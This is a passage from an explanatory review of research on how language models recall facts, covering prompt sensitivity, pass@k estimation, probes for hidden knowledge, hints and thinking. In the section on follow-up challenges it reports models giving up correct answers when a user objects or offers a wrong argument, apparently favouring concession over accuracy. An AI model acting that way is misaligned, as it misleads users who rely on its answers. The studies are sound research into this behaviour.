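Typos moved the state furthest in most models, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues found a similar order in accuracy, with damaged words lowering it more than paraphrases did in every model. Liu and Chu report opposite results in their main text and appendix on whether changing word order matters more than substituting synonyms.

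### Why templates moved the output more than questions did

A language model computes a score for each token, and softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Liu and Chu fitted a statistical model that predicted a token's score from the template and the question. The template explained more of the variation in the score than the question did in every language model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. This is their most surprising finding, because the question determines which option is right.

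The reason may be how the templates end. Some end with "Answer:", after which a letter is the natural next token. Others end with the text of the last option, after which a line break or the start of a sentence may be just as natural. Although a reader would understand all 12 as the same request, they are different prediction problems for the model. The result illustrates the text-prediction account well, but it is less informative about questions whose wording changes while the ending stays the same.

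A template could account for much of the variation in scores without changing which option the model picks. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and raising the scores of all four answer letters equally leaves their order unchanged. Liu and Chu found that the probabilities of right and wrong options changed by similar amounts between prompts, as would happen if some templates made all the answer letters more likely.

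### Do the words "know" and "remember" apply?

Shanahan warns against using words like "know" loosely for language models. He imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob, and then a chatbot, which country is south of Rwanda. Both reply "Burundi". Bob understands that Alice wants to know something, and he could check a map or argue the point with her. A bare language model can do none of this. It might be said to know that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words, but Shanahan regards that as different from knowing where Burundi is. The word "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" in the same way, even though no fact is involved.

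Readers took Shanahan to mean that models are nothing more than predictors. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he replied that he had been discussing when words such as "belief" are appropriate, not what models ultimately are. He thinks "belief" becomes more fitting as a system gains vision, tools or a body that let it find things out. He also doesn't object to saying that a model encodes or stores knowledge, as an encyclopedia does.

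That agrees with much of the storage view. An encyclopedia stores facts but doesn't recall or forget them, because its readers look them up. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the words "recall" and "forget", which suggest that the model itself does some of the looking up.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) compare brains and language models by asking the same questions about both, such as how a partial cue leads to a fuller answer, without matching parts of one to parts of the other. Another reason for caution is that a person given a cue may reconstruct an event from their own life, including its place, time and emotions, whereas a model has no such episodes and may answer from statistical associations alone. The researchers also warn that a component can help to retrieve a fact without storing it.

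The model's lack of personal experiences matters less for the question about Oasis than it might seem, because most people who know where the band first played were not there in 1991. They read it somewhere, and psychologists call memory for such facts semantic memory. It is fairer to compare the model with these people than with someone who was in the audience.

A more practical problem is that researchers use the same memory terms for different parts of the system. Calderon and colleagues look for long-term knowledge in the weights, while Shan, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models*, say that external databases can serve as a model's long-term memory. Li and Li liken the prompt to episodic memory, but Salehjahromi and colleagues say models lack episodic memory in its lived form. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, attributes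 much of the confusion about recall and forgetting to mixing up the weights, the prompt and external storage. If a chatbot loses a name that the user mentioned an hour earlier, the name may have dropped out of the prompt. That can't be why a chatbot fails to name Oasis, because the name was never in the prompt. Saying "it forgot" in both cases doesn't explain either failure.

### Defining memory by behavior

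One reply is that a technical term need not imply a human mind. Engineers speak of metal fatigue without supposing that metal gets tired. Calderon and colleagues define encoding and knowledge "purely in terms of observable behavior", as reaching pass marks on sets of tasks. They use the words by analogy and do not claim that models have human-like cognitive processes, so a model's lack of human experiences, such as going to a concert, is not an objection to their definitions.

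The definitions also help in choosing a remedy. Calderon and colleagues suggest more training data or a larger model for facts that a model has not encoded, and later training in using its knowledge for facts that it has encoded but cannot recall. Yang and colleagues' results support this distinction, because their reinforcement learning repaired few failures on answers that the model had never produced before.

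The definitions establish only that a model succeeds with one prompt and fails with another. They don't establish that it holds a separate item that the second prompt fails to reach, as the image of a lost key suggests. A critic can accept every measurement and still reject that claim. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a stronger claim, which answers alone can't establish. It describes models as depositing and repeatedly invoking "addressable" states, meaning information that the system can find at a definite place.

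### What prediction does not explain

Critics can also be too quick to conclude from uneven performance that a model lacks an ability. A student who passes one teacher's arithmetic tests but only guesses on another's may have memorized the first teacher's questions. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues accept that such unevenness counts against an ability, but only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. For example, models often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few tokens instead of separate letters. Likewise, a model that fails to give a fact when the question is worded one way may still have it.

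*Deflating Deflationism* adds that predicting text and recalling a fact need not be rival explanations. One can describe a person's action in terms of neurons or in terms of what the person wanted, and both descriptions may be true. A model that gives "Burundi" a higher probability than "Uganda" after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" must have something in its weights that favors the right country, so good prediction requires storage in that modest sense.

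They also object that the phrase "next-token prediction" fits any output. If the model had answered "Uganda", that would have been next-token prediction too. *Embers of Autoregression* partly answers this objection because it predicted which answers would be harder. To do the same for two wordings of an ordinary question, a researcher would need to know which continuations each wording makes likely, but companies rarely disclose the text they train on.

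*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) presents two imaginary models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give advice on baking. Both predict the next token, so that description cannot explain why the first is bad at baking. Allen-Zhu and Li's models are a real example. All learned by predicting the next token, but only those trained on several biographies of each person answered questions reliably.

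Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also argue that later training gives a model a new function. They compare the model to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to improve it for children. Shanahan had earlier argued that a model trained on people's ratings still predicts text, but now favors text the raters would approve of. Either way, if raters reward correct answers to casual and formal questions alike, training should reduce how much a question's style affects the facts in the answer. Qin and colleagues did find that almost all the models with such training were less sensitive to rewording than the base models they came from.

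The text-prediction account has a similar difficulty with thinking. It easily explains why the tenth king of Nepal becomes a likely answer once the model has listed the first nine, but not how the model listed those nine correctly when the user's question named none of them.

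## Is a correct second answer more than another draw?

All three accounts explain why a second attempt succeeds, but chance alone can explain some successes. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly each time. A user who asks five times in separate conversations has a 67% chance of getting at least one correct answer ($1 - 0.8^5$), even though the prompt and the weights never change.

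### What repeated sampling can show

An accuracy of 20% can also be an average over two very different groups of questions. Suppose the model has a 40% chance on half the questions and no chance on the other half. It still gets 20% right on a single try, but within five tries it succeeds on only 46% of the questions. After 50 tries, it will have answered about half of the questions correctly at least once, while a model with a 20% chance on every question will have done so for practically all of them.

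So pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ tries, depends on how a model's chances are spread across questions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the consequences. On a single question, the chance of having no correct answer after $k$ tries is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially. The average over a whole benchmark often shrinks much more slowly, because the questions with tiny success rates come to account for nearly all the failures. If the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average chance of failure is

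$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k \, dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

After nine tries, 10% of the questions have still not been answered correctly. If every question had a 50% chance of a correct answer on each try, accuracy on the first try would be the same, but only 0.2% would remain unanswered after nine.

A model that does better on one try can do worse over many. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example with three problems. One model has a 0.1%, 70% and 90% chance of solving them on each try, and another has a 5%, 10% and 25% chance. With one try per problem, the first model solves 53% of the problems on average and the second solves 13%. With 20 tries, the second leads by 84% to 67%, because the first has hardly any chance on the hardest problem.

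Researchers don't know these probabilities and have to estimate them. The obvious method is to take the share of correct answers in a sample and put it into $1-(1-p)^k$. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the standard method, the result is too low on average, because an unlucky sample lowers the estimate more than an equally lucky one raises it. The standard method collects $n$ answers to each question, counts the correct ones, $c$, and calculates how often a random selection of $k$ answers would include at least one of them:

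$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If two of eight answers to a question are correct, there are 56 ways to select five, and six of them contain no correct answer. The estimate of pass@5, the chance that at least one of five answers is correct, is therefore 89%. Treating each answer as having a two-in-eight chance of being correct would give 76%. The overall score is the average of the pass@5 estimates for all questions. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the formula assumes independent draws, so it applies to five new conversations but not to five requests in one conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers.

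*Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) interprets success within several tries as a sign of "latent ability" that a single try would miss. That is reasonable for a long mathematical solution, which is hard to produce by luck, but a short factual answer is easier to guess. If a model has learned only that the band at the Boardwalk was from Manchester, and it picks at random from 20 Manchester bands, it has a 64% chance of naming Oasis at least once in 20 tries, even though it has not linked the club to the band.

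A stricter measure, pass^k, helps separate the two cases. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines it as the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. A model with a 20% chance of success per try gets five in a row right only 0.03% of the time. When pass@k is high and pass^k is low, the successes depend heavily on luck.

### Counting the answers that get worse

People usually ask again when they think an answer is wrong, and stop once they have one that looks right. This makes asking again seem more effective than it is. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and a user repeats only the 50 it got wrong. About 25 of the new answers will be right, so the user may conclude that asking again fixes half of all errors. If the user had also repeated the other 50 questions, about 25 right answers would have become wrong, and accuracy would have stayed at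 about 50%.

If a model has the same chance $p$ of answering a question correctly on each try, the chance of a wrong answer followed by a right one is $(1-p)p$, and the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is $p(1-p)$. These are equal for any $p$, so simply repeating the question should correct about as many answers as it spoils. A follow-up or a new wording improves on another draw only if it corrects clearly more answers than it spoils.

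Models differ greatly in how often they give different answers to a repeated question. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked open models each four-option question in a general-knowledge benchmark ten times. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times.

| Model | Temperature | Consistently right | Consistently wrong | Inconsistent |
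|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 58% | 22% | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 43% | 7% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 78% | 16% | 6% |

At temperature 1, the small model was inconsistent on half the questions, but its total score had a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points between runs because the gains and losses canceled out. Most of the large model's errors were consistent, so asking again in the same words would rarely have corrected them. Models may be less consistent when they have to name a band themselves, because an open question allows many more than four answers.

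As the Feynman test showed, rounding can change the answer to a repeated question even at temperature zero. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it gets 100, because it rounds down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. *LLM-42* (2026) traces changes in the order of addition to the server's chips, which divide up the additions differently depending on how many requests they handle in one batch.

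*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but users don't control which batch their request joins. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because this variation doesn't come from random numbers. Rounding matters only when tokens are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also explains, so a different answer at temperature zero is a sign of a near tie, at least at the first token where the two texts differ.

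Providers can force a fixed order, but this slows the model down. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% with LMSYS's software and 61.5% with Thinking Machines' version.

### Right answers that never come up

Sampling can't reveal an answer that a model never produces. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such answers by defining knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Let $A$ be the set of right answers to a question $q$, including different ways of writing the same name, and let $W$ be the set of plausible wrong answers. If $S(q,a)$ is a score for answer $a$, then

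$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so $K_q$ is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The researchers call knowledge perfect when this share is 100%. Their full definition also averages over every wording of the question.

The result depends on where the score comes from. External scores use only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when prompted to check it. Their internal score came from a probe of the model's internal activity after it had processed the question and a candidate answer. If the internal score ranks answers better than every external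 one, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each, asking who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which record label represents a musician. For every question they drew 1,000 answers at temperature 1, and another model judged which were correct. The reference answer did not come up for 64% of the questions, so they added it by hand.

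The probe ranked answers better than any external score in all 12 combinations of model and topic. Its $K$ was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so hidden knowledge by this definition varies a lot between models of similar size.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine called the B58. The table shows Gemma's scores for four of the six candidate answers. The other two, "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", were wrong.

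| Score | BMW (wrong) | BMW Group (wrong) | Volvo (right) | Volvo Buses (right) | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | 0.761 | 0.001 | 0.012 | about 0 | 3/8 |
| Model's own check | 0.941 | 0.980 | 0.926 | 0.980 | 5/8 |
| Probe | 0.024 | 0.065 | 0.080 | 0.465 | 8/8 |

Only the probe ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 draws, but the model did sometimes answer "Volvo", which also counts as right, so the example is less extreme than it looks. The probe also rated every candidate as more likely wrong than right, and it ranked "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group".

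Gekhman and colleagues found the extreme case in 9% of the questions, where the probe scored the reference answer above every wrong candidate although the model had not generated that answer once in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which required that no correct answer had appeared in any form and that the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

An answer with a probability of exactly 1% would almost certainly turn up in 1,000 draws, so the limit on probability can't have excluded many questions. The drop from 9% to 7.2% probably comes mainly from cases like the Volvo, where the model produced a different form of the right answer.

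For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The probe identified the right answer for only about an eighth of these, or 7.2% of all questions. That is still more than luck would produce if there were many wrong candidates. With 50 of them, a random ranking would put the right answer first only 2% of the time.

The study also shows that an average success rate can be a poor guide to the results of repeated draws. A randomly chosen draw was right 13.3% of the time, but 1,000 draws per question produced a right answer to only 44% of the questions. If every question had had the same 13.3% chance, five draws would have been enough for about half of them, and 1,000 for all.

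Choosing the best of the 1,000 answers was difficult too. Greedy decoding got 21.2% of the questions right. Taking the most common answer got 22.0%, and taking the probe's highest-scored answer got 23.7%. When the researchers added the missing reference answers to the candidates, the probe's choice was right 32.0% of the time.

### Does the probe show that the model knows?

The common objection that a probe may learn a task from its own training, instead of revealing something in the model, is fairly weak here. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, after removing overlaps with the test, so it could not have memorized who makes the B58. It could detect only linear patterns, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 training questions made little difference. The information that separated Volvo Buses from BMW must have come from Gemma.

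The probe doesn't simply favor answers that the model is likely to give. It could have learned to do so, because the right answers in its training were the model's own first choices and the wrong ones were random draws at a high temperature. But it ranked first some answers that never came up in 1,000 draws, and a preference for likely answers would have put those near the bottom.

The more serious problem is that the probe reads the model's activity after the model has received the answer, so it tests recognition, as a multiple-choice question does. Lin, Fu and colleagues' experiments on the reversal curse showed that a model can recognize a name it almost never produces, because seeing the name in the prompt lets it recall the fact stored with that name. In the same way, the model may recall a list of buses that includes the B58 when it sees "Volvo Buses", but not recall the maker when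 it sees "Volvo B58". The probe is good evidence that the weights link the two, but not that the model could get from the question to the answer.

The comparison with the external scores also favored the probe, which learned from 2,000 labeled examples. The model had to check answers without any examples, and the researchers did not try to find the best prompt. Giving it solved examples might have narrowed the gap.

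A probe's score can also track something other than truth. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, and applied it unchanged to the answer the model gave when asked again. If the probe detected truth, its score for a repeated wrong answer should have stayed low. In Qwen2.5 7B, the score for answers that stayed wrong rose by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, even on questions the probe was not trained on. The rise was smaller in Llama 3 8B and not reliable in four other models.

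Tran concludes that in Qwen2.5 7B the probe tracked which answer the model would keep. Gekhman and colleagues' design is less open to this problem because their probe compares answers to the same question in the same position. Tran's result is still a reason not to treat a high probe score as proof of knowledge.

*Inside-Out* uses only one wording of each question, to save computing time. It therefore leaves out the most useful test for someone deciding whether to ask again, which is rewording the question. The results show that repeating the same wording would have been useless in many cases, but not whether a new wording would have produced the answers that the probe ranked first.

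### "Are you sure?"

A follow-up in the same conversation can give the model information about the answer. In the example from the first section, the most likely band was wrong (44%) and Oasis came second (33%). If the user says that the first band is wrong, and the model simply rules it out, the chance of Oasis rises to 59% (33/56). It rises because the user has removed the strongest competitor, even though the model has recalled nothing new about the Boardwalk.

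Tran separated what a user does in a follow-up, such as repeating, agreeing or objecting, from any answer the user supplies. The study used greedy decoding, so the second answers were not random draws. Qwen2.5 7B answered 200 trivia questions, getting 119 right and 81 wrong, and then received different replies to the same answers.

| Reply | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
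|---|---|---|
| "Again, briefly." | 4 of 81 | 12 of 119 |
| Agreement | 2 of 81 | 8 of 119 |
| An objection with no alternative | 12 of 81 | 71 of 119 |
| The right answer, without an objection | 57 of 81 | 10 of 119 |
| A wrong answer, without an objection | 1 of 81 | 77 of 119 |

Asking again corrected almost none of the wrong answers. The objection corrected 15% of them, a much smaller share than in the calculation about Oasis, so the right answer can't often have been a close runner-up. The objection also made 60% of the right answers wrong. A user who objects only to wrong answers would avoid this, but would have to know already which answers were wrong. Supplying the right answer worked well, mostly because the model adopted whatever answer it was given, wrong ones about as readily as right ones.

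Other models behaved similarly. In tests of six more models and other sets of questions, asking a model to answer again corrected at most 11 of 200 answers. The request told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong, which must have discouraged changes. But "Again, briefly." did little better. In larger samples of persistent errors from Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 32B, the most effective message that didn't include an answer corrected about 12%.

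Tran also reports that starting a new conversation fixed none of Qwen2.5 7B's 81 errors. With greedy decoding this is almost inevitable, because the model gets the same input and picks the same tokens. At an ordinary temperature, a new conversation would be a new draw, which would probably fix some of the errors.

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave 200 questions on mathematics and reasoning to commercial models that have since had successors. They tested two separate replies to each first answer, "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" The table shows how many wrong answers became correct and how many correct answers became wrong.

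| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?" | "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7 repaired, 2 spoiled | 11 repaired, 14 spoiled |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6 repaired, 72 spoiled | 11 repaired, 30 spoiled |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 10 repaired, 9 spoiled | 11 repaired, 93 spoiled |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 12 repaired, 6 spoiled | 18 repaired, 14 spoiled |

None of these results shows that a challenge improves on another draw. Gemini repaired seven answers and lost two, but a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 18% of the time. Claude's response to "Are you sure?" matches what redrawing would produce. Wherever the imbalance is clear, the model lost more right answers than it repaired wrong ones. These imbalances also depend on the wording of the challenge in ways that are hard to predict. GPT-5.2 lost more right answers after the mild question than after the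 flat contradiction, while Claude lost more after the contradiction.

Saadat and Nemzer suggest that models back down when questioned partly because they are trained on people's ratings, and raters sometimes prefer a polite concession to a correct answer. On the text-prediction account, a correction is also a likely continuation because "Are you sure?" often follows a mistake in human conversation.

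A challenge can also change a model's answer through its content, without any pressure from the user. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) waited until a model had answered a multiple-choice question correctly, then showed it a model-written argument for a wrong option. The message did not mention that anyone disagreed. Qwen3.5 35B gave up 17.5% of its correct answers, the lowest share, and Llama 3.1 8B gave up 97.3%, the highest. GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4%. All the models ran with thinking off.

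The quality of the argument can't fully explain these changes. One-sentence arguments changed answers about as often as ten-sentence ones, at average rates of 48% and 50%. Telling the model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the rate by 7 points on average and by 19 points for Qwen3.5 4B. The study challenged only right answers, so it can't show how many wrong answers a good argument would have corrected.

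### Repeating a question within one prompt

A user can also write the question twice in a single message. The repetition adds no information and no hint of doubt, but it changes the computation. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activity for each token can draw only on the tokens before it. In "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?", the model processes "band" before it reaches "Boardwalk". If the question is repeated, the model has already processed the whole question before it reaches any word of the second copy.

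In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated the whole prompt for seven commercial and open models from 2024 and early 2025. They compared single and double prompts in 70 combinations of model and benchmark, using a statistical test that compares the number of questions answered correctly only with the double prompt to the number answered correctly only with the single prompt. The double prompt did significantly better in 47 combinations and significantly worse in none. At their threshold, chance alone would have produced about seven significant results, split between better and worse.

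Repetition helped most where the order of the text mattered most. On multiple-choice questions, it helped more when the options came before the question, because without repetition the model read the options before it had seen the question. In an artificial task where the model read a list of 50 names and then had to give the 25th, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%.

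Padding the prompt to the same length with dots did not help, so the benefit came from the repeated words. When the researchers told the models to reason step by step, the advantage almost vanished, with five significant gains and one loss in 28 comparisons. They point out that models often begin their reasoning by restating the question, which has much the same effect.

Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, found no significant benefit, but they repeated only the question. In their main test, the model read a passage once and then answered a question about it. Because the passage already came before the question, a second copy of the question added little, so the two results are compatible.

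Shaier and colleagues also tested the models without a passage, which is closer to the question about Oasis. When the prompt contained the question five times instead of once, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 24% to 30% on one set, and that of Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, rose from 37% to 41% on another. The accuracy of GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 changed by no more than a percentage point on any set. The average gain over all five models and three sets was just under one point. With 500 questions per set, the study could have missed a small real benefit.

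Leviathan and colleagues' benchmarks don't settle whether a correct second answer is more than another draw, because they consist of multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems and lists of names. None tests whether a model can produce an isolated fact from its weights.

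## Does a cue help the model find the answer or supply it?

Unlike a repeated question, a hint can give away the answer. Suppose a model names Oasis only after the user adds "The name begins with O". The model may have retrieved stored information about the Boardwalk, or it may have picked a famous band whose name begins with O. The reply is the same either way, so researchers need controls to tell the two apart. A cue could work in at least five ways.

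| How the cue works | Example for the Boardwalk question | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the answer | "They later recorded 'Wonderwall'" | Give the cue without the question |
| Narrows the options | "The name begins with O" | Give the first letter of a plausible wrong answer |
| Allows inference | "The club mostly booked new Manchester bands" | Ask about facts the model cannot have stored, and see how often it still succeeds |
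| Buys computation | "Let me think", repeated many times | Compare long filler with short filler |
| Makes a stored fact more likely | Facts about other bands that played at the club | Compare with filler of the same length, after removing anything that implies the answer |

A single cue can do several of these things at once. The last is the hardest to establish, because the evidence for it is whatever gain remains after controlling for the others.

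### Hints that give the answer away

Cao, Lin and colleagues (*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, 2021) studied how added text can leak answers to BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They gave it sentences such as "Steve Jobs was born in ____." Adding a paragraph from a document about the subject raised accuracy from 30% to 41%. When the paragraph contained the answer, accuracy rose from 35% to 64%, and when it didn't, accuracy fell slightly.

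The researchers then blanked out the answer wherever it appeared in the paragraph, and accuracy was still 36%. The gain was 21 points where BERT could work out the blanked word from the rest of the paragraph but only 7 points where it could not, so a hint can supply the answer without stating it.

Adding ten solved examples about other people raised BERT's accuracy to 36%. But among candidates of the right type, such as cities, the correct one moved up the ranking about as often as it moved down. The examples helped BERT fill the blank with a city, but didn't help it choose the right one.

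A prompt can even supply facts that the model lacks. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, used known facts to tune prompts automatically, then tested BERT on different facts of the same kinds. BERT got 49% right with these prompts, compared with 31% with prompts written by people. Some of that gain may have come from the facts used for tuning rather than from what BERT had stored, because a simple classifier that only counted words in those facts got 25% right, partly by learning patterns such as Chevrolet making the Chevrolet Impala.

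As a control, the researchers tuned prompts for a copy of BERT with random weights, and it still gave a fair number of correct answers. A random network has no facts to retrieve, so these answers must have come from the tuning. This is a clean test of whether a cue supplies the answer, but it can't be used on an ordinary hint, because a random network can't read English.

For ordinary hints, researchers measure leakage and narrowing separately. *HintEval* (2025), a software toolkit, scores each hint for answer leakage. In one test, its developers had a model write 2,500 hints for trivia questions and discarded the 286 that leaked too much. *Context Convergence Improves Answering Inferential Questions* (2026) measures narrowing. A model lists up to 20 plausible answers, and a hint's convergence is the share of those answers the hint rules out. If "The name begins with O" eliminated 19 of 20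 bands, its convergence would be 0.95. A model could then find the answer by elimination, without knowing anything about the Boardwalk.

### What a first letter can do

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, asked six open models to name a word from its definition. They took the words a model had failed to produce in 21 attempts and gave it the first letter, or the first character in Chinese. For comparison, they gave it 20 more attempts with no cue. The table shows how often the model then produced the word at least once.

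| After 21 failures | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, no cue | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

One definition described the belief that countries should manage their international relations without consulting others. Qwen2.5 72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. When told that the word begins with "u", it answered "unilateralism" all 20 times.

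The comparison with a second round of attempts rules out luck as the explanation for the gain, and the comparison with a wrong letter rules out the possibility that any hint would help. Vague definitions don't explain the gain either, since it was just as large for words that human checkers judged to be the only right answer. But the letter also narrows the options. A model could go through the words it knows that begin with "u" and choose the one that best fits the definition.

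To test this, Xia and colleagues sometimes gave the first letter of a decoy, a real word that was not the answer. English-language models produced the decoy for 14–21% of the items and the correct word for 53–73% of the same items. But the decoys fitted the definitions less well, so a model that simply searched for the best-fitting word would show the same pattern. When the researchers compared only words that fitted equally well, the correct word still came out more often in English, by 29 percentage points, but this comparison used only 44 items. There was no clear difference in Chinese. The researchers conclude that their controls can't distinguish retrieval from a search among words that match the cue.

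The same cue worked much less well on knowledge other than vocabulary. It brought out only 2.0% of the answers on 300 such items, which included arithmetic.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, got far better results with facts by starting the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and letting it continue. In 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English trivia questions, excluding one-token answers. A random first token lowered accuracy. In the models where they tried it, a plausible but wrong token also lowered accuracy, and a general opening phrase made no difference.

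Differences between the two studies probably explain much of the gap. Xia and colleagues used only items that a model had failed 21 times, whereas Sok and colleagues counted every question that greedy decoding got wrong, including near misses. The cue fixed about two-thirds of the errors when the correct first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but less than a third when it had ranked below the top thousand. A token can also be much longer than a letter and so reveal more of the answer, as "Joy" would for Joy Division.

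To check whether the token did more than narrow the options, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. For example, if the cue only supplied information, a model asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics should continue "P", for Paris, no more confidently than "L", for London. In pairs where the model had given both tokens about the same probability, four models continued the correct one more confidently in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. This suggests that the weights linked the question to its answer, though the link might be quite vague. A model that had stored only that the host city was French would also continue "P" more confidently than "L".

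Attempts without a cue give better evidence that the answers were in the weights. Sok and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step and drew 16 answers to each question. Among the questions that the model had first got wrong but got right when given the answer's first token, 77% had at least one correct answer in the 16, compared with 59% of all the questions it had first got wrong. So the model could reach the answer to most of these questions without being told how it starts.

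With Llama 3.1 8B, the first token of the answer fixed more errors than all the longer beginnings combined. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave models more and more steps of a worked solution to reasoning problems. For 68–75% of the problems, a model that succeeded with a certain number of steps could fail when given one more. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, but extra steps can also distract the model.

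### Thinking as a cue the model writes for itself

When a model thinks before answering, nobody gives it a hint, so any useful cue in its thinking must come from its weights. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested what thinking contributes to answering simple factual questions. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B with thinking on and off, using 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a corrected selection from SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which asks for things like a book's author or a musician's record label.

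The researchers drew 100 answers per question in each mode and calculated pass@k for every $k$ up to 100. Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, in some cases nearly doubling it. The gap between the two modes often widened as $k$ grew. If thinking only made likely answers more likely, the gap should have closed, because the model without thinking would eventually produce the same answers.

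Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking brings out answers that are "effectively unreachable" without it. That conclusion is a little strong for 100 draws, since an answer with a 1% chance per draw has a 37% chance of never appearing. But the earlier experiment, with 1,000 draws per question, showed that some answers still don't appear after many more draws.

They summarized the gain in a single number, which averages the relative improvement over all values of $k$ and gives more weight to larger ones. If $a_k$ is pass@k with thinking on and $b_k$ is pass@k with thinking off, then

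$$\Omega = \frac{1}{5050} \sum_{k=1}^{100} k \left( \frac{a_k}{b_k} - 1 \right)$$

The divisor, 5,050, is the sum of the weights from 1 to 100. Values of $k$ above 70 carry about half the total weight and a single attempt carries almost none, so $\Omega$ measures what a model could reach in many attempts rather than what a user would notice in one.

The gain from thinking does not seem to come only from breaking complicated questions into steps. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified called for a single fact, and thinking helped with those too. The benchmark labels questions that need several steps or some reasoning, so the researchers compared $\Omega$ for these with $\Omega$ for the rest. They found no sign of a larger gain on the complex questions, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it was unclear whether thinking helped with them. There were few complex questions, so the comparison could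 have missed a moderate difference.

### How far meaningless text gets

Thinking might help simply because the network does more computation before it answers. As the first section described, Gekhman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was more accurate with "Let me think." repeated in place of its thinking than with no thinking.

Part of that gain might come from turning thinking on, because a model may have had more training in that mode. So the researchers also tried a single "Let me think." with thinking on. The long filler did better than this short one, though they differed only in length. In one example, the model gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It gave the correct year, 2018, with its own thinking or with long filler, but was wrong again with one "Let me think." Its own thinking had only restated the question and planned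 a web search that the model couldn't carry out.

On SimpleQA Verified, the gain from filler grew with its length up to about 2,048 tokens, then shrank at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. No length of filler matched real thinking on $\Omega$.

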